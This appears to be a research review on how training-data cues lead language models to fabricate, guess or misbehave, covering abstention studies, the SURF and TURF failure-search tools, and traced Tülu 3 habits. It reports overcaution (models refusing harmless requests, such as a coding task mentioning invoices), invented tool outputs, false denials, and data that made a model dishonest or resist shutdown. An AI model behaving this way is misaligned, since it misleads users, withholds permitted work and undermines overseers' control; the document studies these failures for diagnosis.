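Removing information from a question and changing nothing else is the cleanest way to measure the effect of a defective prompt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each with and without the name of the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened question is ambiguous, so a good reply would ask which chief.

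The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the shortened questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Differences in which questions the models answered don't explain the increase. Among 469 cases in which a model answered both forms, 97 answers went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right.

As a share of all prompts, though, wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. Right answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, and requests for clarification made up the difference. Counting those requests as errors would have changed the results substantially. The two human raters had done this for many replies, and Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 replies before the analysis.

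The models usually gave no warning that they were guessing. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions, only slightly more than the 22.3% for full ones. Only 27 of 471 answers named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing. But the system prompt included an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have led the models to pick a plausible referent without explaining the choice.

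*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) is a small pilot that varied the instruction directly. Two models received a short reference text and a three-part question, and the text might cover only one or two of the parts. In one case, an applicant for a British visa asks whether the health surcharge is compulsory, whether healthcare is free after paying it, and whether the family is covered. The text covers the surcharge and the family's entitlement but not what the payment buys, so a model could easily guess "yes, it's free".

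With no instruction on how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts the text did cover.

These figures count every claim missing from the text, including true ones, so they measure unsupported statements rather than false ones. They come from 30 cases written by one person. A stricter AI judge put the rates at 85% and 93% before the instruction and 2% and 9% after it. The drop is far too large for the choice of judge to explain. With the instruction in place, the most common remaining fault was overstatement, as when "most programmes require 6.5" became an unqualified requirement of 6.5.

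### Offering a way out

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could decline to answer and give the right reason. It started with questions that the leading models it tested could answer from a supplied passage, then introduced one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts could not settle. The prompt gave a refusal code for each. Of more than 30 models, the best chose the right code for 73.0% of the questions they should have refused. When the questions came with several documents, the best score was 47.4%.

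A model can score low here without inventing answers, because refusing with the wrong code also counts as a failure. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-passage questions, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones, so its miss rate alone would make it look better than it was. Muhamed and colleagues found that versions of the open model OLMo-2 trained with DPO refused more accurately than versions with supervised fine-tuning alone, at every size they tested.

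In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter instruction. They told five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On problems from Song and colleagues' dataset, the models abstained only 17% to 54% of the time. In some of the other responses, the models based their answers on made-up information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, they kept returning to the same doubt until they ran out of tokens.

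The models seemed to detect the defect more often than they acted on it. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the looping responses and demanded an answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of those cases. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and by the end of the reasoning it usually distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. The classifier may have relied on a spurious cue, since its training data paired original problems with machine-written rewrites. Still, a method that monitors this signal and prompts the model to abstain raised the best model's abstention rate from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two points.

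### Training a model to stop and ask

Abstaining avoids a false answer but leaves the user without a true one. In *Pause or Fabricate*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to ask for a missing fact and then solve the problem. They took a set of maths problems, deleted a sentence containing a number from each, and mixed them with an equal number of complete problems. If the model reported that information was missing, the training program supplied it and the model carried on. The reward for noticing the gap halved with each turn the model wasted before doing so. The model received a further reward for solving the problem once it had the missing information, and a penalty for asking for information when none was missing.

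They compared this training to instructing the model that problems might be incomplete, and to supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The table shows how often each model detected that a fact was missing.

| Model | Untrained, no instruction | Instruction only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
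| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |

The instruction alone produced about half as much improvement as reinforcement learning in the weakest model and 83% to 91% as much in the others. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the models interpreted the task. Reinforcement learning made more difference to whether the models went on to solve the incomplete problems. The weakest model solved 61.6% of them after reinforcement learning, compared with 31.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

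The trained models seldom asked for information they already had, and they improved on complete problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on standard school maths rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that checking for gaps encourages more careful reasoning. However, they did not train a comparison model by reinforcement learning on complete problems alone, so practice at maths could explain the gain. They acknowledge that deleting sentences may leave artificial traces, and that real users won't always supply the right fact when asked.

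Other reward schemes also encourage responses more useful than a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds 0.7 points when a model abstains and correctly names what is missing, and penalises it for refusing a solvable problem. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking above giving an answer conditional on the missing fact, and ranks both above abstaining.

### Shortcut, reward or permission

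A model that answers an incomplete prompt may be relying on a shortcut, inferring from the question's form that an answer exists. It may also have learned that guessing is rewarded, or it may have treated the prompt as permission to fill in the missing information. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

Mohammadi did this for permission, and a one-sentence instruction almost eliminated the unsupported claims, so the models could evidently tell which parts the text covered. Nobody had originally told them not to use their general knowledge, so the original rates of 71% and 90% are poor evidence of a shortcut, though they don't rule one out. In the log-odds model, a clear instruction is further evidence about what to do, and it can outweigh a cue that would otherwise decide the response.

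Song and colleagues' prompts allowed "I don't know" both before and after training, so permission to abstain can't explain the fall in abstention they observed. It also doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues' models kept answering after an instruction to add no assumptions. A missing topic in a short text is probably easier to notice than a missing condition in a competition problem, so an instruction that works for one may not work for the other.

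Separating the effect of the data from that of the reward is harder. In reinforcement learning, if every response to a problem receives no reward, the model learns almost nothing from it, so adding unanswerable problems has little effect unless abstaining on them is rewarded. Song and colleagues changed the data and the reward together, so their remedy is consistent with either explanation. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so the drop during that stage of Tülu 3's training points to the data, as does Kang and colleagues' finding that relabelling unfamiliar examples changes when a model abstains.

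A direct test of the shortcut would put unanswerable training problems in one format and solvable ones in another, reward abstention the same way in both, and swap the formats at test time. If abstention followed the format, the model would have learned to use the format to judge whether a problem could be answered. Wang and colleagues came closest to this test when they tied the wording of a question to whether the person in it was unknown.

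## Failures found in released models and traced to their data

Researchers can also start with a strange answer from a released model and look for the training examples behind it. Murray and colleagues suspect that such answers arise from the way developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, or "chunks". Each chunk shows the model how to do something, such as writing code or correcting users' mistakes, but rarely when not to do it. The model may then choose between behaviours based on superficial features of the prompt.

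Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It also rejected most other sums of small numbers. The researchers then tested 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The model always answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?", "Is (2+5)=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear rule for which wordings it rejected. The model evidently had the right sum, so something in the wording must have triggered the denial, but outsiders can't search Anthropic's data for the cause.

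### Searching for misplaced behaviour

SURF, short for Surfacing Unintended Response Failures, automates the hunt for such cases. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. The user writes a rubric that describes one kind of failure, for example contradicting a user who is right. The search then works with attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Each round has five steps:

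1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. One round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The target model answers each prompt.
4. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric, where anything above 70 is an unambiguous failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and uses them to set the odds for the next draw.

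The weight of an attribute a in that draw is

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over the kept prompts that have attribute a

where sⱼ is the score of prompt j. An attribute that occurs in two kept prompts, with scores of 90 and 70, has a weight of 160. One that occurs in a single prompt with a score of 40 has a weight of 40, so SURF is four times less likely to draw it. The search gradually concentrates on combinations that have already produced failures. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Because each search settles on different kinds of prompt, Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel.

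Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child accidentally locked in a room as a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey. GPT-5.1 replied with program code to a list of suggestions that began "If it's sunny, go for a walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, warning that it was probably illegal.

The table gives the percentage of the search's 75 final outputs that violated each rubric.

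| Model | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing harmless requests | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 | 15 | 91 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 32 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 | 0 | 63 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
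| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 | 47 | 100 | 13 |

These figures are shares of prompts that a search selected for failing, so they don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. SURF runs 15 parallel searches, each with ten rounds of 360 prompts, and returns a few of the worst of these 54,000 prompts. The figure could be 100 even if only 75 of the 54,000 (0.14%) had failed.

Comparisons between the models are also uncertain. The attributes come from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may partly explain why Tülu 3 has the highest figure in three of the five columns. Murray and colleagues used Opus 4.5 as a judge, and Opus 4.5 has the lowest figures for contradiction and refusal. It may make these errors less often, or it may judge answers like its own leniently. Only the contradiction column is direct evidence of false statements, since a response can include unneeded code or refuse needlessly without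 saying anything false.

The failures also occurred when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except for maths. It was much lower when they began the Claude prompts with Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that precede conversations in its own apps. App users would therefore probably see fewer of these failures than programmers using the model without these instructions.

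Even a solid set of examples does not establish a general pattern. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between finding cases where a model fails and finding a rule that predicts when it will fail, which needs its own statistical test. They ran several methods in which a language model searches for such rules, and between 40% and 95% of the rules the methods reported were false. The methods came from other auditing studies, so the figures don't apply directly to SURF, but they are a reason not to conclude from a few striking refusals that Sonnet refuses financial programming in general.

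Developers have since replaced most of the commercial models in the table. Anthropic, for example, has moved on to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. No SURF run on the newer models seems to have been published, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the problem has shrunk. Two accounts have since appeared of developers tracing faults in later models to their own training.

### What developers found in their own training

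The better documented of the two failures is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later models. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of all other responses.

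OpenAI compared training outputs with and without creature words and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing the creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a model that never offered the Nerdy personality but used the words even more. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which training rewards the words, the model uses them more often, and developers reuse some of its outputs as training examples.

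The case is useful, although a goblin in a metaphor is not a hallucination, because the habit spread beyond the one condition under which training rewarded it, and because the company with the most access to the data took months to find the source.

The other account comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which cites a finding by Anthropic that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left the dataset out of Opus 4.8's training. This failure is closer to making false statements than the goblins are, but dishonesty covers more than hallucination, and the account doesn't identify any cue that triggered it.

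Ye and colleagues tested whether people can spot such problems by reading the data. They built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but have a side effect, such as making a model resist being shut down, and showed 64 of them to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would induce; guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets. The search that produced the collection favoured data with hard-to-predict effects, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict than these figures suggest. Still, the figures fit the experience of developers who read their data and missed the problem.

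### From a bad answer to its training examples

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1. Because Tülu 3's training data are public, outsiders can trace the model's failures to them. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for a feature of the prompt that could have triggered a bad answer.

The preparation takes place once. A language model describes every prompt in the fine-tuning data with ten attributes, and every response with another ten. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and an algorithm sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. "Informal tone" and "casual register" should end up in the same one. TURF then handles a bad answer as follows:

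1. A judge model describes the answer with ten attributes, without seeing the rubric. Judges that had seen it tended to write useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. Another judge reads the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
4. It looks up the prompts that go with them and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes appears.
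5. It sorts the attributes of the failing prompt into the same clusters. The attribute with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one case, the user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or less and without code, but the model gave a long answer full of code. Of the 1,000 retrieved examples, 847 matched the cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept, 312 matched the cluster for Python and 3 matched the cluster for Korean. The mere mention of programming therefore likely triggered the response, despite the user's explicit instruction.

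TURF's scores are raw counts, so a feature that is common throughout the data will score highly whether or not it is related to the behaviour. TURF also searches only the supervised fine-tuning data, although Tülu 3 went through two further stages of training. Its output is best treated as a lead that needs to be confirmed by an experiment on either the prompt or the training data.

### LaTeX and the missing tool

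The most direct link between a cue and a fabrication in a released model comes from NuminaMath, a maths dataset that makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but in only 0.07% of prompts in the other maths datasets. 65% of NuminaMath's responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to Python, so when it begins a solution that uses sympy, it can only make up the program's output.

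A rough calculation shows how strong the cue is. NuminaMath supplies 6.8% of the roughly 940,000 training prompts, or about 64,000, and 23% of those, about 14,700, contain LaTeX. Even if every other prompt were a maths problem, the 0.07% with LaTeX would add only about 600, so at least 96% of the maths prompts with LaTeX come from NuminaMath. If sympy is as common in the solutions to NuminaMath's LaTeX prompts as in the rest of its solutions, at least 62% of maths prompts with LaTeX have solutions that use sympy. This correlation is much weaker than those for the planted dates and sentence patterns. The model is also trained to some extent to use sympy without the cue, because most NuminaMath prompts contain no LaTeX.

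Murray and colleagues tested the link by adding LaTeX commands and dollar signs to questions from a different collection, MetaMathQA, without changing the problems. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%. Its accuracy fell, which they attribute to invented tool results that were often wrong. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though that stage rewarded correct answers.

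The cue triggers a form of answer that the model can complete only by making things up, even though the mathematics is unchanged. The result is unsupported even when it is correct, because no program ran.

Murray and colleagues report sympy use and overall accuracy, but not how many tool results Tülu 3 invented or how many of those were false. They did not retrain the model without NuminaMath. They also did not test the altered questions on a model with different training data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the clumsy LaTeX itself, which wraps plain sentences in formatting commands.

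### Wrong makers and denied inventors

Two other Tülu 3 failures are false statements. In one, the model sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The training data contain 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, in which the answer to who created an AI model is Ai2. TURF's count for that cluster was 212 out of 1,000, about the maximum possible with so few examples.

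Those 220 prompts are 0.02% of the mix. They were presumably enough because so little else in the fine-tuning data covers the same topic. Pre-training should have supplied some evidence that Anthropic made Claude, since Llama 3.1's knowledge runs to December 2023 and Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the false credit. Murray and colleagues don't report how often it occurs.

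The second failure comes from CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny true inventions as well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not.

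This is almost exactly the shortcut in the made-up training set about capitals and spiders, where a particular phrasing came to signal the answer "No". The causal evidence is also the best of all the Tülu 3 cases, because Murray and colleagues retrained the model and found that removing the denial examples, or balancing them with true inventions, reduced the false denials.

Adding other exchanges before the question made false denials less common, even when those exchanges were also denials. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the format as a short, standalone question and didn't fully recognise it in a longer conversation. Tests with single questions may therefore overstate how often the failure occurs in a long chat.

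Most of the other habits they traced change the form of an answer without making it false.

| Feature of the prompt | What Tülu 3 does | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody asked for | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Headings such as "Context:" | Gives short answers without working | Data-extraction tasks in this layout ask for "YES" or "No" |
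| A maths problem in two parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | The phrase follows 93% of such prompts, in over 100,000 examples |
| The phrase "iPhone 13" | Refuses harmless questions | Several refusals to give technical details of the phone |
| A short, simple question | Writes a story instead, about 8% of the time | Ordinary questions with fiction as the response |

The link between formal words and code came from TURF, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" was common in one source of coding exercises, although nothing in its meaning implies a request for a program.

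The layout case is the best controlled of these. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks, without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed on either measure. The LaTeX experiment lacks such a comparison. However, the errors in the layout case are wrong answers from skipped reasoning and involve no invented facts beyond the answer itself.

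Later training did not reliably remove such habits. In Tülu 3's post-training, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues could not predict which. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions, trained on the same supervised data as the 8-billion-parameter one, also learned the habits, but the smallest model followed them most consistently.

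### Older cases: absent scans and unsupported replies

Researchers had traced fabrications to training data before chatbots became popular. Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with an earlier one and write, for instance, that fluid has increased since the last scan. A system that learns to write reports from single images will copy such remarks, and may describe changes since a scan that never took place. In their 2022 paper *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar traced this problem to the training reports. They used GPT-3 to rewrite a large public collection of reports without the comparisons, and also trained a smaller model to delete words that referred to earlier scans. An existing system did better on clinical measures after they retrained it on the cleaned reports. Some later systems,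 such as Microsoft's MAIRA-2, accept the earlier scan as an input, so they can compare the two.

The original reports were correct, but the radiologist had seen both scans and the system was given only one. It therefore learned from the reports to make statements that its input gave no evidence for.

In their 2022 paper *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues examined three widely used datasets in which people chat about a supplied text. More than 60% of the responses contained material that the text did not support, and models trained on the datasets could amplify the problem. Much of that material was opinion and personal experience, so "unsupported" here often doesn't mean false. In follow-up work, annotators rewrote the unsupported responses in one of the datasets to create FaithDial, a cleaner version.

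Both cases connect real training data to unsupported output more firmly than most of the Tülu 3 cases do. But neither needs a misleading cue to explain it, because the systems learned to write unsupported statements from examples that did so for the same kind of input.

### Sentence patterns in models with known and unknown data

Shaib and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on artificial sentence patterns, also tested whether released models rely on such patterns. They used FlanV2, a collection of language tasks in which each example fits one of a fixed set of templates. They put each example into every template and counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly and unfamiliar if not. Then they reworded the templates, for instance with synonyms that kept the grammar, and compared the model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar templates. They dropped examples that the model got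 right in every template.

The table shows scores on the synonym versions, first for familiar templates and then for unfamiliar ones.

| Model | Mood of a short post | Whether one sentence follows from another | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.38 |
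| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 | Not reported |

OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models that Shaib and colleagues could confirm was trained on these tasks. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because those models may not have been trained on them, and so could not have learned the correlation from them.

A more basic problem, which also affects OLMo-2, is that the method sorts templates by whether the model succeeded with them. If a template failed because it was confusing, a version with synonyms will probably fail too, so a gap should appear in any model that is sensitive to wording for any reason. The fall from 0.85 to 0.48 shows that OLMo-2's success on the mood task depends on the template, but not that grammar is responsible.

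If anything, the results for the other rewordings suggest that OLMo-2 relies more on particular words than on grammar. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on grammar should keep answering correctly when the words stop making sense but the grammar stays the same. When they replaced words in familiar templates with their opposites, OLMo-2 scored 0.46 on the mood task, and when they used random words, it scored 0.15.

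Some of the samples also seem to have been very small. On the mood task, every GPT-4o-mini score is a multiple of 1/8 for familiar templates and of 1/9 for unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with as few as eight or nine prompts. All three tasks measure wrong labels or poor summaries, so the test adds little to the evidence on fabrication.

### Why comparing medical and general models settles little

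In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. We might expect such a gap if narrow fine-tuning data cause hallucinations.

However, the two groups differ in far more than their medical training. The general models included o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reason at length before answering. The medical models included Meditron and MedAlpaca, which date from 2023 and build on early versions of Llama. A newer, larger model with better general training would probably hallucinate less on medical questions than an older one, however the older one was fine-tuned. The 25-point gap reflects all of these differences, so it can't show how much the medical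 data contributed.

A better comparison sets each medical model against the general model it came from. Jeong and Garg (2024) did this for seven medical language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and statistically tied in 49.8%. A related study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested ten medical models on interpreting clinical abbreviations. On one of its datasets, three of the ten beat their base models when the prompt had no solved examples, and none did when it had three examples.

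So medical training often doesn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowers it, but the paired results show no general collapse. They measure accuracy on questions with known answers, and a model can choose a wrong answer without inventing anything. Most of these models also acquired their medical knowledge through further pre-training on biomedical text, so even a clear loss of accuracy would not show that a cue in the fine-tuning data was responsible.

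## Tests of methods for finding shortcuts and the errors they cause

SURF and TURF, the tools that uncovered Tülu 3's false denials, need a trained model that already gives bad answers. Other methods look for cues in the dataset before training, test a trained model for a suspected shortcut, or try to flag false answers as they appear. Researchers have tested the first two kinds mostly on classifiers, which only choose labels, so the results show how well a method finds shortcuts but provide little evidence about fabrication.

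### Hiding half the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each example. If the hidden part is essential to the task and the baseline still does better than guessing, the visible part must contain cues to the answer. In the invented training set about capitals and spiders, a baseline given only the first three words of each question could get every answer right.

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone.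 It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MultiNLI's, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The cues came from the workers' habits. Many wrote contradictions by negating something, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because many premises described dogs. The instructions for SNLI included an example that turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

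One of the best models of the time, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the baseline got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the remaining examples are harder for other reasons.

A low baseline score is less informative, because a model that sees only the hypothesis can't use cues that involve both sentences, such as the number of words they share. The score also needs to be compared with that of a model that sees both sentences. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset designed to be hard for models, a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6% and 41.5%, but the same kind of model scored only 43.3% and 43.0% with both sentences. It had learned to use the premise, since on MultiNLI it scored about 86% with both sentences and 52% to 55% with the hypothesis alone. The low scores therefore reflect how hard the test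 questions are and don't show that the hypotheses are free of cues.

### A test for single words

A partial-input baseline shows that cues exist without identifying them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test for individual words. Suppose a word appears in n examples and a share p̂ of them have a certain label. If the word had no link to the label, the expected share would be p₀, which is one half for two equally common labels. The test computes

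z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

which is the gap between the two shares, measured in standard errors. For a word in 400 examples, 260 of them with one of two equally likely labels, p̂ is 0.65 and the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. So z = 0.15/0.025 = 6, a value that chance alone would reach about once in a billion tries.

Among thousands of words, a few will seem linked to a label by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words they test. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, this raises the threshold to a z-score of about 5. If two labels are equally common, a word that appears 400 times must occur with one label about 62% of the time to reach that threshold, while a word that appears 40,000 times needs only about 51%. A word that appears 20 times, always with the same label, has a z-score of √20, or about 4.5, which is below the threshold.

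A high z is therefore evidence that a link exists, but not that it is strong. Gardner and colleagues model bias by supposing that the people writing the data discard a fraction r of the examples that pair a word with one of two labels. The other label's share of the word's occurrences then approaches 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, and the test needs about 9,000 occurrences of the word to detect the bias. A larger dataset from the same writers will have more flagged words even though no cue has become stronger.

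The test flagged many common words in SNLI that earlier methods had missed, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. To see whether a trained model used such words, Gardner and colleagues gave it one word at a time. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2 points. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. Some datasets have few such words. *CKBP v2* (2023), a set of common-sense statements, had 83 flagged words out of 3,852, and its developers considered the flagged words too infrequent to matter.

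Chatbot training data have no labels, but a developer could instead use a property of the response, such as whether it contains code. Of about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in Tülu 3's data, 85% came from one coding dataset. If the responses in that dataset contain code, the word's z is at least 31, even assuming that half of all responses do. The test would easily have caught this cue if someone had recorded which responses contain code.

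### Is every such link spurious?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every link between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, the word "amazing" on its own should not count as evidence that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may be sarcastic or may have written "not amazing". A model that relies on the word has learned which words reviewers tend to use rather than how to understand the review.

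Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disagrees, using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews, and the z-statistic could be equally high for both. But changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and it is also more likely to fail with other reviewers.

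The absence of a correlation can also be misleading. If writers used negation in exactly half of both positive and negative reviews, neither the adjectives nor the negations alone would predict the label, although the label depends on both. Eisenstein concludes that finding spurious correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, further distinguish between features using two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label. Both are low for a director's name in a film review, so a model should ignore the name. For "not", necessity is high and sufficiency is low, so the word is necessary for the task but a model shouldn't decide by it alone. Removing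 such features from a model's internal representations significantly reduced its accuracy.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) questions whether developers can remove such links by balancing the data, and suggests reconsidering the practice of building large training sets. Eisenstein's view is more useful to a developer looking for the causes of hallucinations. Nearly every word in a large dataset will be linked to some property of the responses, so the z-statistic can only identify possible causes.

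### Questions on which the shortcut fails

A link in the data does harm only if the model uses it. Researchers usually check this with test questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assumed a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" does too. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs that cover this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs.

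Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shared-words rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. The training data help to explain this, because 2,158 MultiNLI examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so the rule was right in 89% of them. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could learn negation as a second cue and still rely on shared words.

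However, a test set like this measures more than reliance on a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MultiNLI examples in which the sentences share most of their words but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than those in the original study, got 93.6% of these right but only 56.2% of the corresponding HANS pairs. The HANS pairs depend on passives and on words such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. The MultiNLI score may also be too high if the model can get many of the answers from negation alone.

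### Proposing and checking cues automatically

HANS covers only the rules its designers suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to come up with the suspects. Their system, also called UNMASK, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words.
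2. Language models check and repair the code, and the system merges duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
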